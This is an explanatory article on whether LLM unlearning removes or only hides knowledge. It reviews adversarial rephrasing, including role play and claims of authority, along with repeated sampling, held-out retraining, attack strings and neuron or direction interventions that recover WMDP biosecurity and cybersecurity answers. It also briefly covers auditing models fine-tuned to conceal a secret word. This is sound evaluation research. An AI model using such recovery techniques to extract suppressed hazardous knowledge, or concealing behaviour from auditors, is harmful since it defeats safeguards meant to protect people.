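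They then tried to recover answers from the four models with changed weights, using TOFU's smallest task, which has 40 questions about two authors. A second language model rewrote each question in eight styles, including role play, hypothetical scenarios and claims of authority, and kept revising attempts that failed. A third model, the judge, compared each response with the correct answer and scored from 0 to 1 how much of that answer had leaked. Any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

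| Method | Forget quality | Average leak rate (%) | Range across the eight styles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5 | – |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 | 47.5 to 87.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 | 50.0 to 85.0 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 | 45.0 to 90.0 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 | 70.0 to 95.0 |

Unlearning made little difference to the leak rates, although three of the four methods had nearly perfect forget quality. *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, Microsoft Research's November 2026 summary of the study, describes this as a gap between information seeming forgotten and being hard to recover.

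Part of the gap arises because forget quality is a weak test here. It is a p-value based on the largest difference, across all cut-offs, between the unlearned model and the retrained reference in the share of questions with a truth ratio below the cut-off. With only 40 questions, it stays above 0.05 unless that difference exceeds 0.3. With more questions, a smaller difference is enough to lower it. SPUL's forget quality fell from 0.266 with two authors to 0.001 with 20, which Gupta and colleagues call a collapse, but the largest difference also fell, from about 0.23 to 0.14.

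The clever wording may not have mattered much either. One of the eight styles was little more than the plain question with a request for a full answer, and it produced leak rates of 77.5% to 82.5%.

The leak rates are hard to interpret because the researchers give no figure for a model that had never learned about the authors. Such a model would sometimes guess correctly. The paper's main example of a leak is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model could guess from his name. Repeated revision gives the model more chances to guess correctly. The judge also makes mistakes. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand and disagreed with the judge on three. In two of these, the judge had counted something the model made up as a leak. For instance, the model said that an author's father was an architect, when he was a florist.

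Other leaks can't be luck. For example, the model unlearned with NPO repeated word for word a 27-word sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his writing. So some of the knowledge certainly survived, but the share may be well below 73%.

The researchers also translated the plain questions into seven languages, and only 2.95% of the answers counted as leaks. However, they measured leaks by word overlap, which may have missed correct answers in other languages, and they report no figure for the original model for comparison.

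### Indirect questions and repeated attempts

A tester can also ask about something close to the target. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) does this with text that is related to the forget set but distinct from it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) examines whether someone can infer a deleted fact from the facts a model still has. In tests on real encyclopaedic knowledge, the remaining facts made this possible, even when the model held them with low confidence. But this isn't evidence that the target is still in the weights, since the retrained reference could make the same inference.

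Repeated sampling takes advantage of the fact that chatbots normally choose each token at random, according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. If an unlearned model gives the right answer 2% of the time, a single attempt will usually suggest that the fact is gone. But the probability that the answer appears at least once in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

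*Leak@k*, a paper about this problem, has the subtitle *Unlearning Does Not Make LLMs Forget Under Probabilistic Decoding*.

Repeated questioning also makes a correct answer more likely from a model without the knowledge. A model that picks a birth year at random from 100 equally likely years has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts. Repeated questioning is therefore evidence of surviving knowledge only if the unlearned model does better than the retrained reference with the same number of attempts.

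### Telling the model to think again

Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, studied ordinary conversation instead of attacks. They unlearned WMDP's biosecurity material and asked each multiple-choice question twice. In one version, they told the model when its first answer was wrong and required it to choose one of the other three options. In another, they only asked it to reconsider, without saying whether it had been right. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, in per cent:

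| Model | First answer correct | Second answer correct, after a wrong first one | Correct after reconsidering | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9 | 48.9 | 65.5 | 57.4 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 25.7 | 66.8 | 48.0 | 26.8 |
| NPO with retain loss | 25.4 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 30.0 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 36.8 | 26.8 | 55.2 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

After gradient ascent or NPO, the second answers were right far more often than chance. They were also right more often than the original model's second answers. This makes sense because the original model mostly missed questions about facts it hadn't learned, while the unlearned models also missed questions about facts the original had learned.

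The results from asking the model to reconsider are stronger evidence, because the request contained no hint about the answer. After gradient ascent, the model changed 25.5% of its answers and its accuracy rose by 22.3 percentage points, so at least 87% of the changes must have been from a wrong answer to the right one. The original model's accuracy did not improve when it was asked to reconsider.

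However, gradient ascent and NPO had also reduced these models to near guessing on MMLU, so the models had lost much more than biology. They may have stopped handling multiple-choice questions properly until the second request restored that ability. The answers were still in the weights, but the experiment provides little evidence about milder unlearning that leaves a model usable.

RMU did leave the model usable, and here questioning recovered almost nothing. When told that it was wrong, the model changed its answer only 17.6% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the original. Pan and Wang suspect that the model had become rigid rather than lost the knowledge, and another of their results supports this. When the conversation began with questions about biosecurity, the RMU model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 55.2% to 23.0%. When it began with questions about sociology, accuracy rose to about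 61%. If the model merely lacked some facts about biology, earlier questions about biosecurity should not make it worse at unrelated subjects such as history. It behaves more as if biology text switches off its ability to answer any question, which is close to what RMU trains it to do.

### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Questioning can only recover what a model can still express, so testers also change the weights, for example by fine-tuning. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model unlearned with RMU. Fine-tuning the model on just five examples from the retain set raised its accuracy on the hazardous biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

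If a tester fine-tunes an unlearned model on the forgotten material, a good score afterwards may only show that the model has learned it again. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposed the held-out retraining test to avoid this problem. The tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts, then asks about others that nobody could work out from them.

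Suppose a model has learned the years in which 100 invented lighthouses were built, such as 1871 for Carrow Point and 1904 for Sel Rock. The years are random, so knowing some of them doesn't help in guessing the rest. A developer applies unlearning to all 100, and the model's score on four-option questions drops to chance. A tester then fine-tunes the model on the correct years for 80 of the lighthouses and asks it about the other 20.

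| Model | Correct out of 20 before retraining | Correct out of 20 after retraining on the other 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned the years | 5 | 5 |
| Learned them, then unlearning removed them | 5 | 5 |
| Learned them, then unlearning suppressed them | 5 | 18 |

The training can't have taught the model anything about those 20 lighthouses. It could only get the model to answer lighthouse questions properly again. Guessing would get 18 or more of the 20 right about once in 600 million attempts, so the years must have been in the weights throughout.

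Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights of the trained model and U the unlearning method. The information is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

In the example, this means that if the model had originally learned 1872 for Carrow Point instead of 1871, its weights after unlearning would not differ predictably. High accuracy on the held-out facts shows that the weights do differ predictably.

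They applied the test mainly to Llama-3-8B, using three sets of facts the model had learned in its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and questions from WMDP with overlapping questions removed. For each set, they retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers, all tuned so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. After retraining, every unlearned model was at least 88% as accurate as the original model after the same retraining.

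This figure is a ratio of raw accuracies, so guessing inflates it. If the original model scores 70%, a model that reaches 88% of that scores 61.6%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the original model is 45 points above chance and the retrained model is 36.6 points above it. By this measure, retraining recovers 81% of the knowledge, which is still most of it. Retraining also recovered knowledge after stronger unlearning. When the researchers used RMU so aggressively on the historical dates that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, retraining brought accuracy on the forgotten dates back to a high level.

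The results were different for facts the model had learned just before unlearning. Deeb and Roger taught it random birth years for invented people, then made it forget them. RMU again failed to remove the facts. But with the other two methods, accuracy after retraining was below 35%, compared with up to 31.2% for a model that had never learned the birth years and was retrained in the same way. By this test, little of the knowledge was left. Deeb and Roger suspect that recent fine-tuning makes shallow changes, which are easier to reverse. If so, TOFU, whose facts are also taught by fine-tuning, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from the original training. However, they tried only one such data set.

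### Why other people's names can bring a name back

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that wording explains much of why training on some facts can bring back others, at least in TOFU.

Researchers made a Llama model forget ten authors, focusing on questions that give an author's birthplace and date of birth and ask for the full name. Then they fine-tuned it on one of two sets of questions. The first set asked other things about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in the same format as the forgotten questions. They counted a recovery only if the model gave the forgotten author's exact full name, which it was very unlikely to do by chance.

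After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the first set restored none of the forgotten names, even though the set was about these authors and contained their names. Retraining on the second set, which never mentioned them, restored names within a few updates. It also recovered more than the first set did after unlearning with NPO and with a third method, SCRUB.

To find out why, the researchers divided each answer into a template, such as "The author's full name is", and keywords, in this case the name. They measured the model's average loss on each part, where a higher loss means a lower probability. As unlearning went on, the loss on the template grew relative to the loss on the name. Suppressing the template is an easy way to meet the training objective, because all the answers share it and the model can't give the name in its usual way if it never begins the sentence.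 Training on other authors' names makes the template likely again, and the model then gives the forgotten name too.

Earlier researchers attributed this kind of recovery to shared subject matter, but they had trained for longer on the more relevant texts. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues gave each text the same number of training steps and took the best result for each, most of the advantage of related texts disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that designers use as filler, worked about as well as descriptions of the characters.

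If rigid wording is the cause, varying it should help. The researchers had GPT-4o rephrase the forget questions in many ways before unlearning. Unlearning then made the template and the name unlikely to about the same degree, and after 50 unlearning steps, fine-tuning on other authors' names no longer brought back the forgotten ones. The model also kept more of what it was supposed to remember, with an average score of 0.31 on the retained authors, compared with 0.16 with the original wording. The forgotten names may still be in the model, since this tests only one known way of recovering them.

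### When the test supplies the answer

The held-out test assumes that the facts are independent, but Feng and colleagues show that this assumption can fail where it seems safest. They used Phi-1.5, a language model released before TOFU existed, so it couldn't have learned about TOFU's fictional authors. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of these authors and tested it on questions about the others. Its accuracy improved significantly, although it had seen nothing about the authors it was tested on. The questions must contain patterns that help the model guess. For example, true options might tend to be more detailed than false ones, or names might suggest countries.

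Prompts can carry information too. One automated attack searches for a string of 100 tokens that improves a model's answers when placed before a question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

Feng and colleagues estimate that storing the answers to 55% of the 1,300 biosecurity questions in WMDP takes about 1,430 bits, at two bits per answer. The string could therefore, in principle, contain every answer that the model seemed to recover, but this doesn't show that it does. The search used fewer than ten questions, which don't reveal the answers to the other 1,290.

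They also trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, used it to find an attack string, and gave the string to the original model. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as a sign that the string carried knowledge into the model. The string may also have helped the model use what it already knew.

Results also depend on the form of the answer. With an attack string, an unlearned model chose the right letter for 53.9% of the biosecurity questions, but it was right only 26.3% of the time when it had to write out the answer. Retraining also restored accuracy much more when the testers compared the probabilities of the four letters than when they compared the probabilities of the answers' text, especially after NPO. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) likewise warns that multiple-choice scores can hide how an unlearned model responds when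 it writes freely.

Still, a model without the information couldn't get a letter score far above 25% unless the test gave hints. Success in one format and failure in another therefore suggests that the model still had the knowledge and the test only partly recovered it.

The best control for hints is to put a model that never had the knowledge through the same test. Deeb and Roger did this for the invented birthdays, where 31.2% is the level that patterns and luck can explain. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) did it for image classifiers. Fine-tuning restored accuracy on the forgotten examples after a wide variety of unlearning methods, but accuracy stayed at 50% in a model retrained without those examples. The Microsoft and UMass study would be much more informative with such a comparison, which would have been easy to add.

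Such a comparison model usually doesn't exist for knowledge from a model's original training, because every large language model's training data covers topics like the Second World War. Some of the 88% that Deeb and Roger found could therefore come from patterns in the questions. But it seems unlikely that such patterns could raise a model's accuracy most of the way from guessing to its original level on three quite different sets of questions.

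Another solution is to retrain on something that plainly can't contain the answers. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, fine-tuning on school mathematics problems raised accuracy on WMDP for five of six unlearning methods. The models were also tested on MMLU to check whether the training had just made them better at exams, but MMLU scores rose along with WMDP scores for only one of the methods. Yet judging by the models' written responses, only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers seemed genuine. The rest came with contradictory reasoning or broken text. This is a good reason to follow Feng and colleagues' recommendations to limit how much information a test may introduce and to report results in several answer formats.

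### When a test finds nothing

A test that recovers no knowledge may be too weak. The RMU model revealed very little in conversation, but RMU models failed the held-out retraining test. Retraining may also miss knowledge if testers try too few training settings. Deeb and Roger tested a model treated with RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After they tried a wide range of settings, the model did as well on the held-out questions as the original model did after fine-tuning.

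Testers can check whether a test is strong enough by trying it on a model whose knowledge they hid on purpose. Deeb and Roger built such a model by training only the first half of its layers on random birthdays, until it got 98% of them right. They then made it forget some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. The layers that had learned the birthdays were untouched, so the knowledge had to be there. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the targeted birthdays to 35% and left it at 82% on the others. Retraining on some of the targeted birthdays brought accuracy on the other targeted ones back to 83%.

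So the test can find hidden facts even when a model hides only some people's birthdays. Deeb and Roger point out that it could still fail if a model hid each fact separately, because recovering 80 facts would not help recover the other 20. This may be a concern for instance-level targets, because in Kim and colleagues' experiment on TOFU, forgetting hardly spread from one fact about an author to another, and recovery might not spread either. The low recovery of the invented birthdays could therefore mean that the model hid them one by one, although the result from the model with deliberately hidden birthdays is evidence against this.

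Shankar and colleagues note that no standard benchmark tests an unlearned model against an attacker who has the weights, knows which method the developer used and designs the attack accordingly. The held-out test comes closer than most, but it works only for separate facts. It can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming, because practice on some programming tasks teaches a model to do others.

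## What do the insides of unlearned models show?

Questioning or retraining a model shows only its outputs. Researchers who have the weights can also trace an answer through the network to find where it disappears. This doesn't require holding back a set of unrelated facts or training the model on anything that might teach it the answers.

A language model is a stack of layers, around 30 in models of the size discussed here. For each token, the model keeps a list of several thousand numbers called the residual stream. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

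Much of what a layer adds comes from its neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the running sum, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number. If x is the running sum, the neurons of one layer change it like this:

new x = x + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

The vectors w are the same for every text, and only the activations a vary. Attention, another part of the layer, also adds information from earlier tokens.

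A direction is a fixed line through this space of several thousand dimensions. Moving the running sum along one direction might make "John" more likely as the next token, while moving it along another might garble everything the model writes. Researchers can measure how far the running sum extends in some direction. They can also remove that part of the sum, or change some neurons, and then check whether the answer changes.

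### Junk in the running sum

RMU was an obvious method to examine this way, since its loss acts directly on the running sum at one layer. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024) found that RMU works mostly by adding so much "junk" to the running sum whenever the text concerns a hazardous subject that the model's output becomes incoherent.

Arditi and Chughtai then used a simple intervention to clear out the junk. The model became mostly coherent again on hazardous subjects and regained a significant part of its hazardous knowledge, though not all. They conclude that RMU has a shallow effect, the flooding, and a deeper one that keeps some knowledge inaccessible even after the junk is removed.

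The shallow effect would explain why biosecurity questions made Pan and Wang's RMU model worse at unrelated subjects later in the same conversation. The deeper effect is harder to interpret, because RMU may have destroyed some of the knowledge, but the intervention may also have left some junk behind or removed something useful with it.

### Asking for the answer instead of the letter

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined a much wider range of methods. Shone did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They studied publicly released models unlearned on WMDP-cyber, the cybersecurity part of WMDP, to find out how each family of methods lowers accuracy and whether the facts remain. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

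Part of the evidence comes from scoring the same questions differently. The usual test gives the model a question with four lettered options and asks for a letter. The alternative leaves out the letters and compares the probabilities the model gives each answer's text. The two methods can produce different results. Suppose the question is which port web servers normally use for encrypted traffic, and the right answer is 443.

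| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the answer's text |
|---|---|---|
| A. 22 | 0.27 | 0.002 |
| B. 80 | 0.25 | 0.006 |
| C. 443 | 0.24 | 0.020 |
| D. 8080 | 0.24 | 0.001 |

On the letter test this model chooses A and seems to be guessing. It would also rarely write the right answer, 443, which has a probability of only 2%. But 443 is more than three times as likely as any of the other answers, which suggests the model has kept the connection between encrypted web traffic and that number.

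To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to compare the options, choose one and match it to its letter. Unlearning can break any of these steps while leaving the model's knowledge of the answer intact. A multiple-choice prompt also contains more text on the unlearned subject than the question alone, which may matter if such text disrupts the model.

凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news article about the research, reports that the researchers tested 23 unlearned models on 1,987 questions. Some models scored close to 25% when asked for a letter, as if they were guessing. But when the researchers compared full answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right one first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

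It makes sense to count only the questions the original model got right, because the others can't show whether unlearning removed anything. But a model with no knowledge left could still get most of them right. Suppose the original model answers 28 of 100 questions from knowledge. On the other 72 it relies on biases, such as a preference for certain phrases, which give it the right answer a quarter of the time, or 18 times. It gets 46 right in total, close to what small models usually score on WMDP-cyber. Now suppose unlearning removes all the knowledge but leaves the biases. The model still gets those 18 right, along with about a quarter of the 28 it used to answer from knowledge, or 7. That makes 25 of the original 46, or 54%.

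This is an extreme case, since unlearning probably also changes a model's habits, and a model that guessed afresh would get only about 25% right. Still, the count of 14 doesn't distinguish between a model that ranks the right answer first on 55% of these questions, which might know nothing, and one that does so on 80%, which almost certainly knows something.

Full answers aren't always the more revealing format, either. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, letters sometimes revealed more.

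### Two ways to hide an answer

Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of the unlearned models with those of the originals to find out how the answers get lost. According to 凤凰网, they found two main mechanisms.

In the first type, text about cybersecurity triggers a disturbance in the model's internal computation that keeps the answer from forming properly. Text on other subjects doesn't trigger it. Shone and Dunlap call this "backdoor"-like, after a form of tampering in which someone trains a model to behave differently whenever a certain phrase appears. They link it to "generalizable" unlearning, and 凤凰网 reports that the methods that looked most successful on the letter test were of this type. Arditi and Chughtai's findings on RMU from two years earlier fit the same description.

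In the second mechanism, the answer forms normally partway through the network, but the model suppresses it shortly before the output. 凤凰网 lists four methods that work this way: gradient ascent, NPO, its variant SimNPO, and TAR, which was designed to withstand later fine-tuning. These models changed mainly in a group of neurons that were already active on all text. Unlearning made their activations 3 to 50 times as strong, and up to several hundred times as strong with TAR. *Erase or Hide?* likewise describes neurons that hide the target knowledge by adding a strong negative influence.

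If an unlearned model suppresses answers on one subject by increasing the activity of neurons that are active on all text, its answers on other subjects are likely to get worse too. This may be part of the reason gradient ascent and NPO so often harm general abilities, as they did in Pan and Wang's experiment.

The two mechanisms look different to someone who reads the running sum layer by layer. One can track the margin, which is how far the right answer's score is above or below the scores of the wrong ones. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) mainly measures forgetting on WMDP by accuracy, but uses such a margin for its experiments inside the model. Accuracy changes only when the right answer overtakes the others, while a margin also shows when an intervention has brought it closer. The margins in the next table are invented. A positive number means the right answer is ahead.

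| Model | Halfway up | Near the top | Output | Output after undoing the hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Answer suppressed near the output | 3 | 6 | −2 | 6 |
| Computation disturbed by a trigger | 0 | −1 | −1 | 6 |
| Knowledge removed | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A tester can recognise suppression near the output by reading only the running sum, because the right answer is ahead until late in the network. But a disturbed model gives the same readings as one that has lost the knowledge. To tell them apart, the tester has to remove the disturbance and see whether the answer forms.

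### What an intervention can prove

According to 凤凰网, the researchers intervened in two ways. In one, they took several of the models, which had about 460,000 neurons each, and returned only a few dozen neurons, or roughly one in 10,000, to their state before unlearning. Some of the suppressed answers then moved back to first place.

This result may not show that the unlearned model still contained the facts. The restored state comes from the original model, which had the knowledge, so restoring it could in principle have put back facts that unlearning had deleted.

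Indirect evidence suggests that this isn't what happened. Facts seem to be spread over many neurons. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, with a range of 44 to 273 for 15 of the 18 facts they tested. A few dozen neurons are therefore unlikely to hold the answers to many separate questions about cybersecurity. If the restored neurons include neurons active on all text, they are even less likely to store particular facts.

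The other intervention avoids most of this problem. On questions about cybersecurity, unlearning had shifted the models' internal signals in one overall direction. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT (also the original name of RMU), the researchers removed only the part of the signal in this direction. The share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

Removing a single direction adds very little information to the model. The direction is the same for every question and describes how unlearning changed the model, not which answers are right. It is hard to see how it could supply hundreds of separate answers about cybersecurity, so most of the recovered answers must already have been in the weights. The held-out retraining test relies on the same principle. The rise is also too large for habits of wording to explain, since a model with no knowledge got at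 most 54% in the example above.

Intervening on a model can establish more than reading its activations. If an intervention changes the answer, the thing changed affects what the model does. A researcher who only reads activations may find a pattern in the middle layers from which a program can work out the right answer, but the model may not use that pattern. If the researcher trained the program on questions and answers, the program may also have learned something about the subject itself.

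Interventions need controls, though, because any change to the running sum may have effects unrelated to the theory being tested. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tests whether unlearning hides facts behind the model's ordinary refusal of dangerous requests. Earlier research found that refusal depends on a single direction, so the test is to remove that direction and see whether the facts return. The experiments compare this with a matched control and with the removal of several random directions. If removing a random direction restored as much knowledge as removing the refusal direction, refusal would not be what hid it.

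A still better control, as with retraining, would be to apply the same intervention to a model that never had the knowledge. Invented facts like those in TOFU would make this possible.

Nine models did best on the stricter test, in that they didn't rank the right answer first on most questions. The K-FADE and CUT models were presumably among them, because they ranked it first on less than half of the questions before the intervention. Most of the answers came back once the researchers removed a single direction, so at least some of the nine had hidden their knowledge more effectively than the other models. The 16% to 28% of answers that did not return may really be gone, or may be hidden in some other way.

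### Measuring the shape of knowledge

All these interventions take effort, and each is designed for a particular way of hiding knowledge. A test that detected knowledge directly from a model's activations would be much more convenient. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that doesn't require attacking the model or having it write an answer.

The method compares each question with a version from which the identifying names are missing. "Which house did Harry Potter join at school?" might become "Which house did the boy join at school?" For each pair, the researchers subtract one set of activations from the other:

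Δvᵢ = h(qᵢ) − h(aᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the original question, aᵢ is the anonymous version, and h is the average activation across all tokens at a chosen layer. The grammar is much the same in both versions, so it mostly cancels out, and the remainder should be what the name adds. The reasoning is that if the model knows about Harry Potter, the name should push the activations in a similar direction in every question, while an unknown name should push them in scattered directions.

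To measure the scatter, Peleg and colleagues divide the pairs into ten groups and compute the average direction of each group. One of their scores is

scatter = 1 − average of cos²(angle between the directions of two groups)

where the average runs over all pairs of groups. If the ten directions are identical, the score is 0. If they are all at right angles to one another, it is 1.

They tried this on ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 96 questions about Harry Potter and 100 about TOFU's invented authors. None of the models could answer any of the TOFU questions. In every model the scatter was greater for the invented authors, by an average of 0.686. They also trained a simple classifier on eight such measures from nine of the models and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each model. It told the known subject from the unknown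 one without error in nine of the ten. For each measure they used the layer that best separated the two subjects, which makes the differences look larger, but they report that a fixed layer four fifths of the way up worked about as well.

However, the two sets of questions differ in more than whether the model knows the answers. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world with a small cast. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so 100 questions must cover at least five unrelated people. Removing "Harry Potter" takes much the same thing out of every question, while removing the names of authors from different countries takes out something different each time. The differences might therefore scatter even in a model that knew all about these authors. Peleg and colleagues again found clear separation when they repeated the comparison with Star Wars and with a second set of Harry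 Potter questions, but these are also single fictional worlds compared with the same invented authors. A more convincing test would be to ask a model the same questions about the authors before and after teaching it about them.

The paper also includes two theorems, and the first gives an idea of what they can show. Take a set of vectors of length one, and let R be their effective rank, roughly the number of different directions they occupy. Then the average squared distance D² between two of them satisfies

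D² ≥ 2 − 2/R

If R is 1, the vectors may all be the same. If R is 10, D² must be at least 1.8, close to the value of 2 for vectors at right angles. The second theorem gives a bound in the other direction. If no two vectors point away from each other and their entropy (another measure of how many directions they occupy) is low enough, they must be close together. Peleg and colleagues say that the theorems help to separate knowledge from mere suppression of behaviour. But the theorems hold for any vectors, so they show that different measures of scatter agree, not whether scatter means that the model lacks the knowledge.

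The most important test for unlearning is whether the method can tell suppressed knowledge from removed knowledge, and its perfect score on known and unknown subjects doesn't show that it can. Measuring its error rate would require unlearned models in which the knowledge is certainly gone, and the researchers note that the ideal comparison, a retrained reference model, is too expensive. They instead tested whether the geometry predicts how much an attacker can recover.

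The researchers applied five methods (gradient ascent, RMU, two versions of NPO and a related preference method called DPO) to three models with seven or eight billion parameters, to make them forget Harry Potter, Star Wars or Shakespeare. They counted unlearning as successful if the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell below 0.10 on the forgotten subject and the model kept at least 80% of its original score on retained material. They then attacked the unlearned models in four ways and compared the results with the geometry in 44 or 45 cases.

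For attacks that put helpful context in the prompt, cases with more scatter tended to show less recovery. The rank correlation was moderate, at −0.51, so scatter accounts for about a quarter of the variation in how the cases rank on recovery. Because the cases share three models and three subjects, they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

Other measures predicted the success of other attacks, and Peleg and colleagues report that the direction of the relationship depended on the type of attack. An increase in scatter after unlearning could therefore suggest more resistance to one attack and less to another. The measure is hard to use as a general test of removal, though it may help a developer decide which attacks to try.

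RMU is also hard to assess with this measure, because it deliberately distorts the activations the measure depends on. If it fills the activations for a question about Harry Potter with noise, the difference between that question and its anonymous version will change whether or not the model still has the facts. The measure did distinguish RMU from methods that act mainly on the output, even when the models' answers scored the same. So it can detect what kind of change a method has made inside the network, but that doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

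### When a search inside the model finds nothing

Evidence that a model still has hidden knowledge is much easier to interpret than evidence that the knowledge is gone. If an intervention restores answers that the intervention itself couldn't have supplied, the model still had the knowledge. If it restores nothing, the knowledge may be gone, or the researchers may have looked in the wrong place or removed the wrong direction.

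Models recall facts by several routes at once. Shone and Dunlap traced these routes in their companion post and found that the neurons involved usually represent concepts related to the fact. In one case reported by 凤凰网, they intervened on the neurons that help a model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. The model instead named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. It still had enough related knowledge to give a sensible wrong answer, as one would hope after a clean removal. But the same result could occur if the researchers had blocked every route they knew about and others remained.

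Neurons also contribute to more than one kind of output, which makes it harder to remove knowledge cleanly and to confirm that it is gone. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps the model produce "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting it to remove knowledge about hacking could also affect what the model says about the Bible. If a developer keeps the neuron for that reason, someone who later finds it active on a question about passwords can't conclude that the knowledge of hacking survived.

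Shone and Dunlap also tested how well neuron readings help to find what a model hides, though they used models fine-tuned to have a known hidden behaviour, not unlearned models. One such behaviour was giving hints about a secret word but never saying it. Claude Opus 5.5 audited 58 of these models three times each. According to 凤凰网, it identified the behaviour in 40% of audits when it could see only the model's outputs, and in 61% when it could also push the model further in the direction that fine-tuning had changed most. When it had neuron readings as well, it succeeded in 75%.

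Examining the models' internals therefore helped a great deal. But every one of these models contained something hidden, and the best-equipped auditor still failed to find it in about 44 of its 174 attempts. The failure rate for unlearned models could be quite different, because hidden facts may be easier or harder to detect than hidden behaviour, and because the same Claude model judged whether the auditor was right. Shone and Dunlap also note that neurons need no training of their own but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

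## Does success with few examples show that knowledge was only suppressed?

When 30 documents work as well as 600, it is tempting to conclude that the model has kept its knowledge and merely stopped using it. The argument has four steps:

1. Thirty documents can't contain most of the facts that the benchmark tests.
2. After training on them, the model fails on nearly all of those facts.
3. The training must therefore have taught the model something general, such as reacting badly to biology, and can't have erased the facts one by one.
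4. A general reaction leaves the individual facts in the weights, so the model has only suppressed them.

A rough calculation shows how many answers each document would have to contain if training erased facts one by one. WMDP has 1,273 biosecurity questions, and Zephyr-7B answered 64.65% of them correctly before unlearning. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, it knew about 670. After RMU with 30 random documents, the same calculation gives about 50. Each document would therefore have to contain about 20 of the roughly 620 lost answers, compared with about one per document for the full set of 600.

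### Do the documents contain the answers?

Hu and colleagues checked how well WMDP's full set of forget documents matches its questions. They searched the documents for words of seven or more characters from each correct answer. At least one such word appeared for 92.9% of the biosecurity questions, but for only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

A document can share a word with an answer without teaching it. Hu and colleagues read the first five cybersecurity matches, and four were coincidences. In one, the answer to a question about passwords mentioned a "special character", and the search had found "specially" in a document about graphics memory. In the only real match, a document showed the right command with a different option. They estimate that the documents teach the answers to just 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions.

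That would be 200 to 300 of the 1,987 questions. By the same calculation as before, RMU with 30 documents made the model lose about 470 cybersecurity answers, so none of the documents would give at least 170 of the lost answers. But the rate of one real match in five is very uncertain, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 72%. The documents would then give the answers to about a third of the questions, enough to cover all the lost answers. The word search also misses short answers, such as a port number.

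Another result from Hu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their own method, SHRED, targets particular tokens in the forget documents. It lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions by only 3 to 5 points, unless they used settings harsh enough to ruin the model's general knowledge. RMU, which disturbs the model's processing of the whole subject, lowers accuracy much further. Hu and colleagues conclude that a low WMDP score can come from real removal or from broader disruption. *EvoMU* (2026) describes WMDP as a test of "targeted capability suppression rather than memorization removal".

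If the documents and questions match this poorly, the puzzle isn't specific to small forget sets. Unlearning on the full set also makes the model fail questions that the documents don't answer. Using 5% of the set makes the mismatch more obvious, but in both cases the forgetting has to spread beyond the documents' contents, as intended in WMDP's design.

### Why 30 documents can stand in for 600

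One rival explanation is that the documents are redundant. Suppose the gradient that each document contributes to unlearning has two parts:

gᵢ = m + dᵢ

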